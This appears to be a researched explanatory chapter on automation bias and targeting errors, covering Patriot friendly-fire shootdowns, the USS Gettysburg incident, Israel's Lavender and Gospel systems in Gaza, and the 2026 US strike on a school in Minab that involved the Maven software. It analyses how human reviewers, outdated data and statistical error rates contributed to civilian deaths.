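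In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's lead investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq. This is Hawley's own account of his foresight, but the Army's board of inquiry reached similar conclusions, criticising a "blind faith in technology" and training that consisted of rote drills. Between the two wars, the Army had shortened its training for Patriot crews and staffed them with less experienced people.

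Hawley's team studied the shootdowns in 2004 and blamed automation bias, which psychologists have also measured in experiments, but avoided putting too much of the blame on the crews. Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to watch for mistakes, which people do badly when mistakes are rare. The general who asked for the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The controls could also be poor. Hawley recalls in *Machine Failing* that an insect could have changed the settings on one early version of the controls by landing on it. The Army fielded that version anyway because it had already spent the money.

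### Missed targets and mistaken launches

The failures of 1991 and 2003 called for different remedies. At Dhahran in 1991, the system never proposed a target, so requiring human approval for every launch would have changed nothing. A restart would have helped, and so might a second radar with a correct clock. In 2003, the system raised a false alarm, and a person with independent information could have recognised the error.

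Stricter rules for firing reduce mistaken launches but increase the risk of missing a real attack. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but if one had, a battery might again have let it through. The Air Force still held this authority when he wrote in 2017.

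Better information can reduce both missed missiles and attacks on friendly aircraft. A working transponder, a shared picture of air traffic or a rule based on Iraq's actual weapons would have made the Tornado easier to recognise without making a real missile harder to shoot down.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which serves the same purpose as standby but more reliably. An operator has to consent to each engagement, and returning a launcher to "ready" is no longer enough to fire it. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the software's classifications. Hawley thought these changes were incomplete. As of 2017, training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes also recurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

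In Britain, the commander who reviewed the board's findings recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a ground or air controller after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado modified so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that this work was under way.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

More than 20 years later, the US Navy found some of the same faults on one of its ships. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen.

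The ship's IFF had failed several times during its deployment, and the people on watch did not know it was down that night, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. Observers on the cruiser also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. As in 2003, the crew had neither a reply from the aircraft nor an accurate view of nearby air traffic.

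The investigators found that the ship's captain decided to shoot, and that his decision was "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. Automatic firing does not seem to have been a cause. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

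U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, but it does not mention the equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected many ships, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis, the ships' weapons control system. The Navy removed many of the investigation's conclusions before publishing it, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigation gave to each cause.

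Friendly fire incidents have continued. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December. The F-16's pilot ejected safely. The military attributes the December case to "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire, and is still investigating.

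## Israel's Lavender and Gospel target-selection systems in Gaza

Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 240 hostages. Israel's air campaign in Gaza then used up targets faster than officers could find them by hand, and two software systems helped to supply more. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to bomb. Lavender, which Israeli intelligence officers reportedly used, scores people on how likely they are to be militants, based on their contacts, phones and movements.

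The fullest account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these systems during the war spoke to Abraham anonymously. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject central parts of their account, and the target files that could settle the dispute are not public.

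### Buildings and people

The military said publicly on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that AI had produced 100 targets a day during the Gaza operation of May 2021, whereas officers had once found 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures are for targets proposed, not bombed.

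The number of attacks also rose. By the military's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, nearly 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in the 51-day war of 2014. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value three weeks into the 2014 war.

The Gospel's recommendations include the homes of suspected militants. The military says that an analyst must investigate each recommendation independently and an authorised officer must approve it. A source who worked in the army's target-producing division said that staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt judged by how many targets they produced.

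Lavender reportedly gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100. Its engineers supply data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program looks for characteristics these people share, then rates everyone else by how many they have. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

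Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who published a paper on Lavender with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock in June 2026, calls Lavender's method positive-unlabelled learning. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), he explains that the program starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them. Most classifiers would also learn from examples of people known not to be militants. Without those examples, it is harder to tell how often the program is wrong about the general population.

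According to the officers, names from Lavender went into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a person entered the family home. An officer then compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a limit, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night.

### The military's reply

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said the database was not a list of confirmed militants it could attack, and that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It also said that analysts had to verify each target independently and that commanders had to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. The military has since added that nobody may be treated as a target solely because they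 are in the database, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*.

The army's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The speaker, "Col. Yoav", ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender. He described a system that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He may have meant an earlier system, because he said the army first used it in 2021, while Abraham's sources said Lavender was developed for the current war. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

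There is good evidence that Israel scored people in this way, but the claim that officers barely checked the results rests on anonymous testimony from officers about what they did. The military cites its directives, but the officers say the army gave general permission, about two weeks into the war, to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If so, the two accounts can't be reconciled by supposing that staff ignored the rules.

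Critics also question how much the witnesses could have known. In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 anonymous Israeli military insiders describe the bombing. Its title is a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. The Jewish Chronicle opinion article *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that intelligence staff produce early estimates and do not make the final decision to strike. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some participants had been involved in final authorisation.

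That objection matters most for claims about what senior commanders approved, and less for claims about how carefully staff checked Lavender's results, because the checking was their own job. One of the officers in the 2024 investigation also said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes.

### Four assumptions about a target

Lavender's scores are useful only if people who behave like known militants usually are militants. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 gives examples of behaviour that such a system could treat as suspicious: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not name Lavender, and Human Rights Watch (2024) cautioned that outsiders do not know exactly what data Lavender uses. If it does use these signs, the war made them much less informative. By late November 2023 about 1.7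 million people in Gaza had fled their homes, so changing homes and borrowing phones had become ordinary. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police, rescue workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

The program also depends on correct training labels, which mark people as militants or not. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who rescue people. A wrong label does more damage than a wrong entry in a target database, which endangers one person and those around him. If a program learns from a rescue worker's records that he is a typical militant, it may raise the scores of hundreds of other rescue workers who make similar calls.

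Lavender also relied on phones staying with their owners. One officer, B., said that militants often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or someone else, and that this caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The air force then bombed the new user at home with his family.

Finally, the target has to be at home when the bomb falls. One source described an alert at 8 p.m. and a strike at 3 a.m. By then the target had moved to another house with his family, but two other families with children were still in the building. Three sources said they knew of a strike on a family home when the target was not there.

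In *NAZA*, a soldier described checking whether a man was at home by hacking his 12-year-old daughter's phone, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). That is better evidence than a phone's location, but it also goes out of date within hours. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports another soldier's account of a father who had gone out and left his phone behind. The bomb killed his two young daughters. Each case rests on one anonymous witness.

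Some of these errors come from false or outdated information, and correct records of who had each phone would have prevented them. Others would remain even with perfect records, such as when a militant's brother resembles a militant in the data because he phones him every day.

### What 90% accuracy means

The officers, who spoke anonymously, said that before the army approved Lavender for general use, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. At its peak the system marked as many as 37,000 people. If 10% of those were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not necessarily killed. B. said that the army "took out thousands of people", but the officers gave no total for how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

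"Accuracy" can mean the share of militants that a system finds, or the share of marked people who really are militants. When militants are rare, the two can be far apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 of a territory's 1,000,000 adults are fighters, and that a system finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 3% of everyone else:

fighters marked = 0.90 × 30,000 = 27,000

civilians marked = 0.03 × 970,000 = 29,100

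More than half of the people marked are civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to 1. Such false positives are a problem in any search for something rare. Patriot crews faced the same difficulty in 2003, when friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

Lavender's reported 90% accuracy is the share of marked people who were correctly identified as militants, since staff sampled people the system had already marked. The figure already reflects how rare militants are, so it would be wrong to adjust for their rarity again and conclude that most of the 37,000 people marked were civilians. But 90% is a demanding standard. In a hypothetical territory with 970,000 civilians, a system that correctly marked 27,000 fighters could wrongly mark only 3,000 civilians, or about one in 320, and still meet it.

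The result also applies only to the threshold that was in use when staff took the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. The last row of this table, again with invented numbers, shows what a lower threshold might do:

| Setting | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilians among those marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of fighters, wrongly marks 3% of civilians | 27,000 | 29,100 | 52% |
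| Finds 90%, wrongly marks 0.31% | 27,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| Lower threshold: finds 95%, wrongly marks 1% | 28,500 | 9,700 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold adds 1,500 fighters and 6,700 civilians, so more than four in five of the newly marked people are civilians. An officer who still relied on the original 10% error rate would greatly underestimate the chance that a new target is a civilian.

The error rate may have been higher than 10% when Lavender's list was at its longest. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, the list contained 33,300 militants, more than the highest estimate. If there were 30,000 militants and all were on the list, the other 7,000 names, or 19%, were wrong. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad could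 account for part of the difference, and the pre-war estimates may have been too low.

How the checkers defined "affiliated" matters more than the size of the sample. If they used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a ministry clerk as correctly marked. In a sample of 300, chance alone could easily move the result by three percentage points, which would put the number wrongly marked between about 2,600 and 4,800.

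A witness in *NAZA* said that Lavender had an error rate of 15% and linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. These figures don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, since a person can have several phones and the system may have changed. The Times of Israel criticises the film for not giving most speakers' military roles, which makes it hard to judge how a witness would know such figures.

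### Twenty seconds for each person

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The army assumed that any female target was a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check would catch cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but miss those where he had given it to his son or brother, which by B.'s account were more common.

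The 20-second check saved a lot of work. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at that rate. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours, which would occupy 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts for about 46 days. That would have been slow for a campaign attacking hundreds of targets a day, but a military whose target-producing division already had hundreds of staff could have done it.

Some officers defended the shortcut. One told Abraham that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and that in war one has to accept the software's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief may well impair judgment, but B. also said that everyone there, himself included, had lost someone on 7 October, so grieving people still chose the threshold and the number of civilian deaths to accept.

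His routine looks like automation bias, but according to the officers, the reviewers were also following a standard set by the army, which had decided that a man's voice and a high score were enough to approve a target.

### Deaths that better identification would not prevent

Many of the reported deaths would have occurred even if Lavender had made no errors. The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after examining each case at length. After 7 October it treated every member of Hamas's military wing, of any rank, as a target. The IDF says that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its legal policy did not change during the war.

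Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. For some senior commanders it reportedly exceeded 100. Later reporting supports part of this account. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, a separate investigation based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews traced the looser limits to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, which let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians.

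The military now acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge each strike. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a fixed number cannot establish that a strike is lawful. Sarah Harrison, a former lawyer at the US Defense Department, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some cases and would definitely not be in others. In the American campaign against Islamic State, by contrast, the usual limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was zero, according to a US general who helped run it.

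A witness in *NAZA* said that commanders had approved up to 500 civilian deaths for one target, which is the highest figure and the least well supported. The military denies planning, approving or carrying out any such strike, and The Times of Israel found that its English subtitles made the claim sound more definite than the spoken Hebrew did.

The policy can affect the number of civilian deaths much more than the error rate does. One officer described a typical house as containing one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 1,000 houses with one target and ten civilians in each, killing everyone inside, and 10% of the targets are not militants. The strikes kill 10,100 civilians, of whom 10,000 lived with the targets and 100 were men the software wrongly marked. If perfect identification prevented the 100 mistaken strikes, 9,000 civilians would still die. If commanders replaced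 those strikes with strikes on 100 real militants at home, 10,000 would die, only 100 fewer than before. An enforced limit of five civilians per strike would rule out all 1,000 strikes.

The limits depended on an accurate count of the people in a house, and the officers said that the count was often wrong. Software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. When half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten registered residents counted as five people. If all ten had stayed and taken in ten relatives, 20 people would be inside, but the strike would still be allowed under a limit of five. One source said that the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. The IDF says that it combines several methods to get the most accurate estimate it can.

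The choice of bomb was also a matter of policy. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs destroyed whole houses. The military replied that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. Both statements can be true, since the unguided minority may have been used mainly against junior militants. US intelligence estimated in late 2023 that about 45% of the munitions were unguided.

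Ben Daniel's central argument in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) is that the scale of the bombing did more harm than the software's mistakes. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The head of the military answered that it did not have 5,000 approved targets. This fits B.'s memory of superiors shouting for more targets. In both accounts, people demanded more targets and the software helped to supply them.

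It is less certain that the bombing needed AI to reach this scale. In the first five days, half of the targets were high-rises and public buildings, which the army could choose without scoring individual people. The officers say Lavender received general approval about two weeks into the war, when the count of dead children had already reached 1,903. But the Gospel may have contributed to some of those early strikes, and nobody outside the military can say how many.

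Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials reportedly accept a total of about 70,000. Senior Israeli officers estimate that two or three civilians died for every militant, which implies about 50,000 civilian deaths. None of these figures measures how many people died in strikes that Lavender or the Gospel proposed.

The army may not know either. After earlier strikes, intelligence staff checked whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers said the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time. Without it, the army lost the best way to find out whether the 10% error rate was still correct, or how often the target had been away from home.

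Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home, but they disagreed about when it stopped. One said the practice lasted only a week or two. Others said the army gave general approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that officers added tens of thousands of names to the tracking programs weeks later. They attributed the change to American pressure, a shortage of bombs, and the tracking programs becoming less useful because most homes were already damaged or destroyed and most people had fled, and none gave Lavender marking the wrong people as a reason.

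## The US strike on a school in Minab in 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation also published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, and the main American intelligence database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The software used for Minab passed on this false record, which people had written and never corrected, whereas Lavender reportedly inferred who was a militant.

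The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. The public knows them only from what anonymous officials who took part in the investigation told Bloomberg. Satellite images, missile fragments and a UN inquiry support two parts of their account, that the missiles were American and that the building was plainly a school. No comparable evidence supports their account of how staff relied on software.

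### The people killed

The missiles struck at about 11:15 a.m., according to Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and about 260 pupils were present, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

Nearly all the counts of the dead come from Iranian authorities, and they differ. Within a week, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, but Reuters could not confirm the figure (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Iranian state media have given a total of 168, most of them children (NHPR, *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Iranian authorities gave the New York Times the highest figure, at least 175. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated it with the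 words "including scores of civilians", so it may also include people killed at the base next door. The group matched some names on lists to photographs or footage of body bags and caskets.

Local authorities counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, gave a breakdown in November that adds up to the same total. Mehr News Agency reported it as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to fetch their children, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic, and one teacher's unborn child.

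### A record that nobody corrected

The school had changed in ways that anyone could see from above. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the base, and builders appear to have finished them by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a public website. The officials told Bloomberg that at least one American analyst noticed the changes, but the main database stayed the same:

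| Date | At the site | In the main US database |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 2016 | Part of an IRGC compound | IRGC facility |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base | IRGC facility |
| 2018 | Painted walls, football pitch and playground markings | IRGC facility |
| 2019 | An analyst notices the changes and records them in another system | IRGC facility |
| February 2026 | About 260 pupils in class | IRGC facility, recommended as a first-day target |

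The analyst's 2019 note had no effect because it was stored in a system that wasn't connected to the database planners used. Similarly, 97 emails about Knight Capital's router had no effect in 2012 because nobody read them.

According to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch summarised, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied outdated data about the building, and officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. The coordinates were accurate, since the missiles hit the building that the officers had chosen. Only the description of the building was wrong, so better-guided missiles would have made no difference.

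It is less clear which images the officers used. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported in June that they had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls, which were finished by 2017, and the playground, which was visible in 2018. Either the imagery was older than reported and the officers needed newer images, or it showed the school but nobody recognised it, and they needed to look more closely.

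The officers may also have had a second piece of bad information. The UN inquiry found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This is consistent with the officials' account, because anyone who thought the building belonged to the IRGC would have found such a report believable. But it would mean that the old record was not the only reason for choosing the target.

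American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Even if 99.9% of the entries behind those strikes were correct, about one target would have been wrong.

### From the database to the first day's target list

The military calls the steps from first intelligence to launch the "kill chain". Analysts identify a possible target, imagery specialists study pictures of it, targeteers work out how to attack it, lawyers consider whether the attack is lawful, a commander approves it and a crew launches the weapon. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, now comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews and draws on more than 150 sources of data. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure its long-term funding. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Hudson (2026),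 in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

Centcom wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such a list, including working out how each target serves the operation's aims, used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the investigation.

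People then reviewed the site at several stages and remained highly confident that it was military, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's findings. Repeated reviews offer much less protection when every reviewer relies on the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers misses a wrong label one time in five. If they all consult separate evidence, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If they all take the label from the same database entry, the chance is still one in five, because a false entry that gets past the first reviewer gets past everyone.

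The reviewers also had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, after negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war. Laurie Blank, who was a special counsel at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that "haste can lead to errors". In remarks quoted by NDTV, she distinguished targets that appear during a battle from targets chosen in advance, particularly when a country starts the operation by choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed it had about a minute to save itself, whereas the building in Minab and the other fixed sites on the list could not move.

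Maven's speed did not force anyone to skip checks. Commanders could have used the hours it saved to recheck old entries, but according to the officials, they had a deadline for an overwhelming first strike, and the software let them prepare enough targets in time. Without Maven, Centcom would have started from the same false record, and slower manual work might or might not have exposed the error. Nothing published so far shows that software selected the school as a target by itself, although some headlines about Bloomberg's story described an "AI kill chain" behind the strike.

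### Staff who expected the software to catch old data

The officials said that some people at Centcom relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence about a target. It is not clear why they expected this. Their trust resembles automation bias, but in the usual case people accept a wrong answer from a machine. These staff apparently believed that Maven was checking for such problems when it was not, so they took the absence of a warning as a good sign.

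Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to see a tool's role differently from how its contract defines it. In this case the misunderstanding should have been easy to correct, because Palantir employees, including former senior officers, work at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running.

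Marta Bo, a researcher on the law of war at the Asser Institute in The Hague, puts more of the blame on how the military set the system up. Bo wrote in March that planners can choose which data such platforms use, and that the platforms can already flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If so, someone at Centcom failed to use an available function. Palantir says that spotting bad intelligence was not its job. This is compatible with Bo's account, because a program can display the date of information without judging whether it is still true.

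After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target and for errors that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work. This is harder than flagging an old date. For Minab, the function would have had to detect a playground in recent images or find the analyst's note from 2019, which it could have found only if someone had connected the two systems. The addition shows that software could attempt the check that some of the staff had thought they already had. It does not show that the old software was defective, since a company may add a check that it never promised.

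Even a crude rule about the age of entries might have been enough. It would be better to send old entries back for review than to reject them automatically, which would remove many lawful targets, because bases rarely move and most old entries are probably still correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 of the first 1,000 targets had entries nobody had reviewed for five years, and that comparing each with a recent image took half an hour. The work would take 150 hours, or one ten-hour day for 15 people. The rule would have to block approval of a target until the comparison was done, because staff in a hurry can dismiss a warning, as the trader at Citigroup did in 2022 with hundreds of warnings at once.

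### What is known about Claude's part

Reports after the strike said that Maven had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the Iran campaign. It is unknown whether Claude handled the Minab site, and The New York Times reported that this attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions. Bo concluded from that reporting that Claude was probably not the main cause of the error and that human error was the key factor.

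Bo wrote this six months before the officials told Bloomberg that staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Their statement suggests that software played a larger role in the strike, but it does not implicate Claude specifically. Maven had used other AI to sort drone footage and images since 2017, so staff could have trusted Maven too much without using a language model.

On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because the investigation was ongoing. Such questions can be hard to answer even with full access because, as Bo points out, it is often difficult to reconstruct how an AI system reached a recommendation. Bo suggests that armed forces keep better logs of each decision.

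Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the use of AI in the strike had not crossed the company's "red lines", according to Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*. The article comes from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, so it is a weak source for what he meant. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and a strike that officers approved involves neither. His reported remark therefore helps show the limits of the company's policy, but it is not evidence that Claude took part.

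### The civilian-harm review that did not happen

Pentagon teams working to prevent civilian harm might have assessed the site differently. The Biden administration built up these teams after a US drone strike based on a misidentification killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. A 2022 Pentagon strategy called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risks to them in depth. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

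The cuts reduced several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's own team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to a lack of staff and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Given that decision, restoring the old headcount would not have guaranteed a review. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory.

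This kind of review is useful because it depends less on the label in the target database. A targeteer asks whether a military site is worth attacking, while a civilian-harm specialist asks who lives, works or studies there and may check street maps, recent photographs or a school's website to find out. The teams also suggested less risky ways to carry out a strike. A night strike would still have destroyed the school, but the classrooms would probably have been empty.

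Current and former officials told ProPublica, in Allam's article, that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm across the previous year's strikes. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg about Minab said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. The size of the target list is one reason for doubt. If a review took an hour, ten people would have needed 100 working hours each to get through 1,000 targets, and one person would have needed 1,000. Even the full team would have had to choose which sites to review, though a compound next to a town, with an entry about ten years old, would have been a sensible choice.

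Centcom has since shown renewed interest in protecting civilians. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in 2026 that it was working on better protection, and in October it held a symposium on the subject in Tampa. Neither step committed Centcom to reviewing targets before a strike.

### The UN mission's findings and the American response

On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. That is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. The UN Human Rights Council appointed the mission's three independent experts, whose conclusions are not binding. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd, another southern town, on the same day as the Minab strike. The United States denies any involvement in the Lamerd strike.

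The UN experts had no access to Iran. For their whole report, most of which is about the Iranian government's killing of protesters, they interviewed 73 witnesses and studied satellite images, videos and photographs, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). They relied partly on press reports about the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry to identify who fired the missiles, so the UN report and the press accounts are not fully independent. The physical evidence is stronger. A weapons inspector told Drop Site News that fragments in images from the school all appeared to come from Tomahawks, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, and the United States is the only party to the war that has them.

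The mission found that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by the attack on the base next door. Survivors said that the school was hit twice. The mission found no sign that anyone was using the building for military purposes. It found that the officers had aimed at the building without checking properly, which it described as recklessness that went beyond negligence. It did not find that they knew it was a school, so the claim in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on a campaigning anti-war site, that the United States "intentionally targeted" a school is accurate only in the sense that the officers meant to hit the building.

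The mission could call the strike "indiscriminate" even though it was precise. The word usually suggests bombs scattered over a wide area, but in the law of war it also covers an attack that is not properly directed at a military objective, even if the missile hits exactly the chosen building. Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness or intent. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, likewise argues that a reckless strike may be criminal even if nobody meant to hit a school.

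The mission's conclusion depends on what the Americans knew. The mission wrote that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". But by the officials' account, the people who reviewed the target were confident that it was military. If that is right, perhaps nobody who approved the strike was aware of the risk, while the analyst who had noticed the changes in 2019 had no part in the decision. Recklessness is easier to establish if everything that any American analyst once wrote down counts as the state's knowledge. A criminal trial would have to attribute that knowledge to one officer, which is much harder. However, officers who approve more than 1,000 targets in a few days could reasonably be expected to know that some of the records are old.

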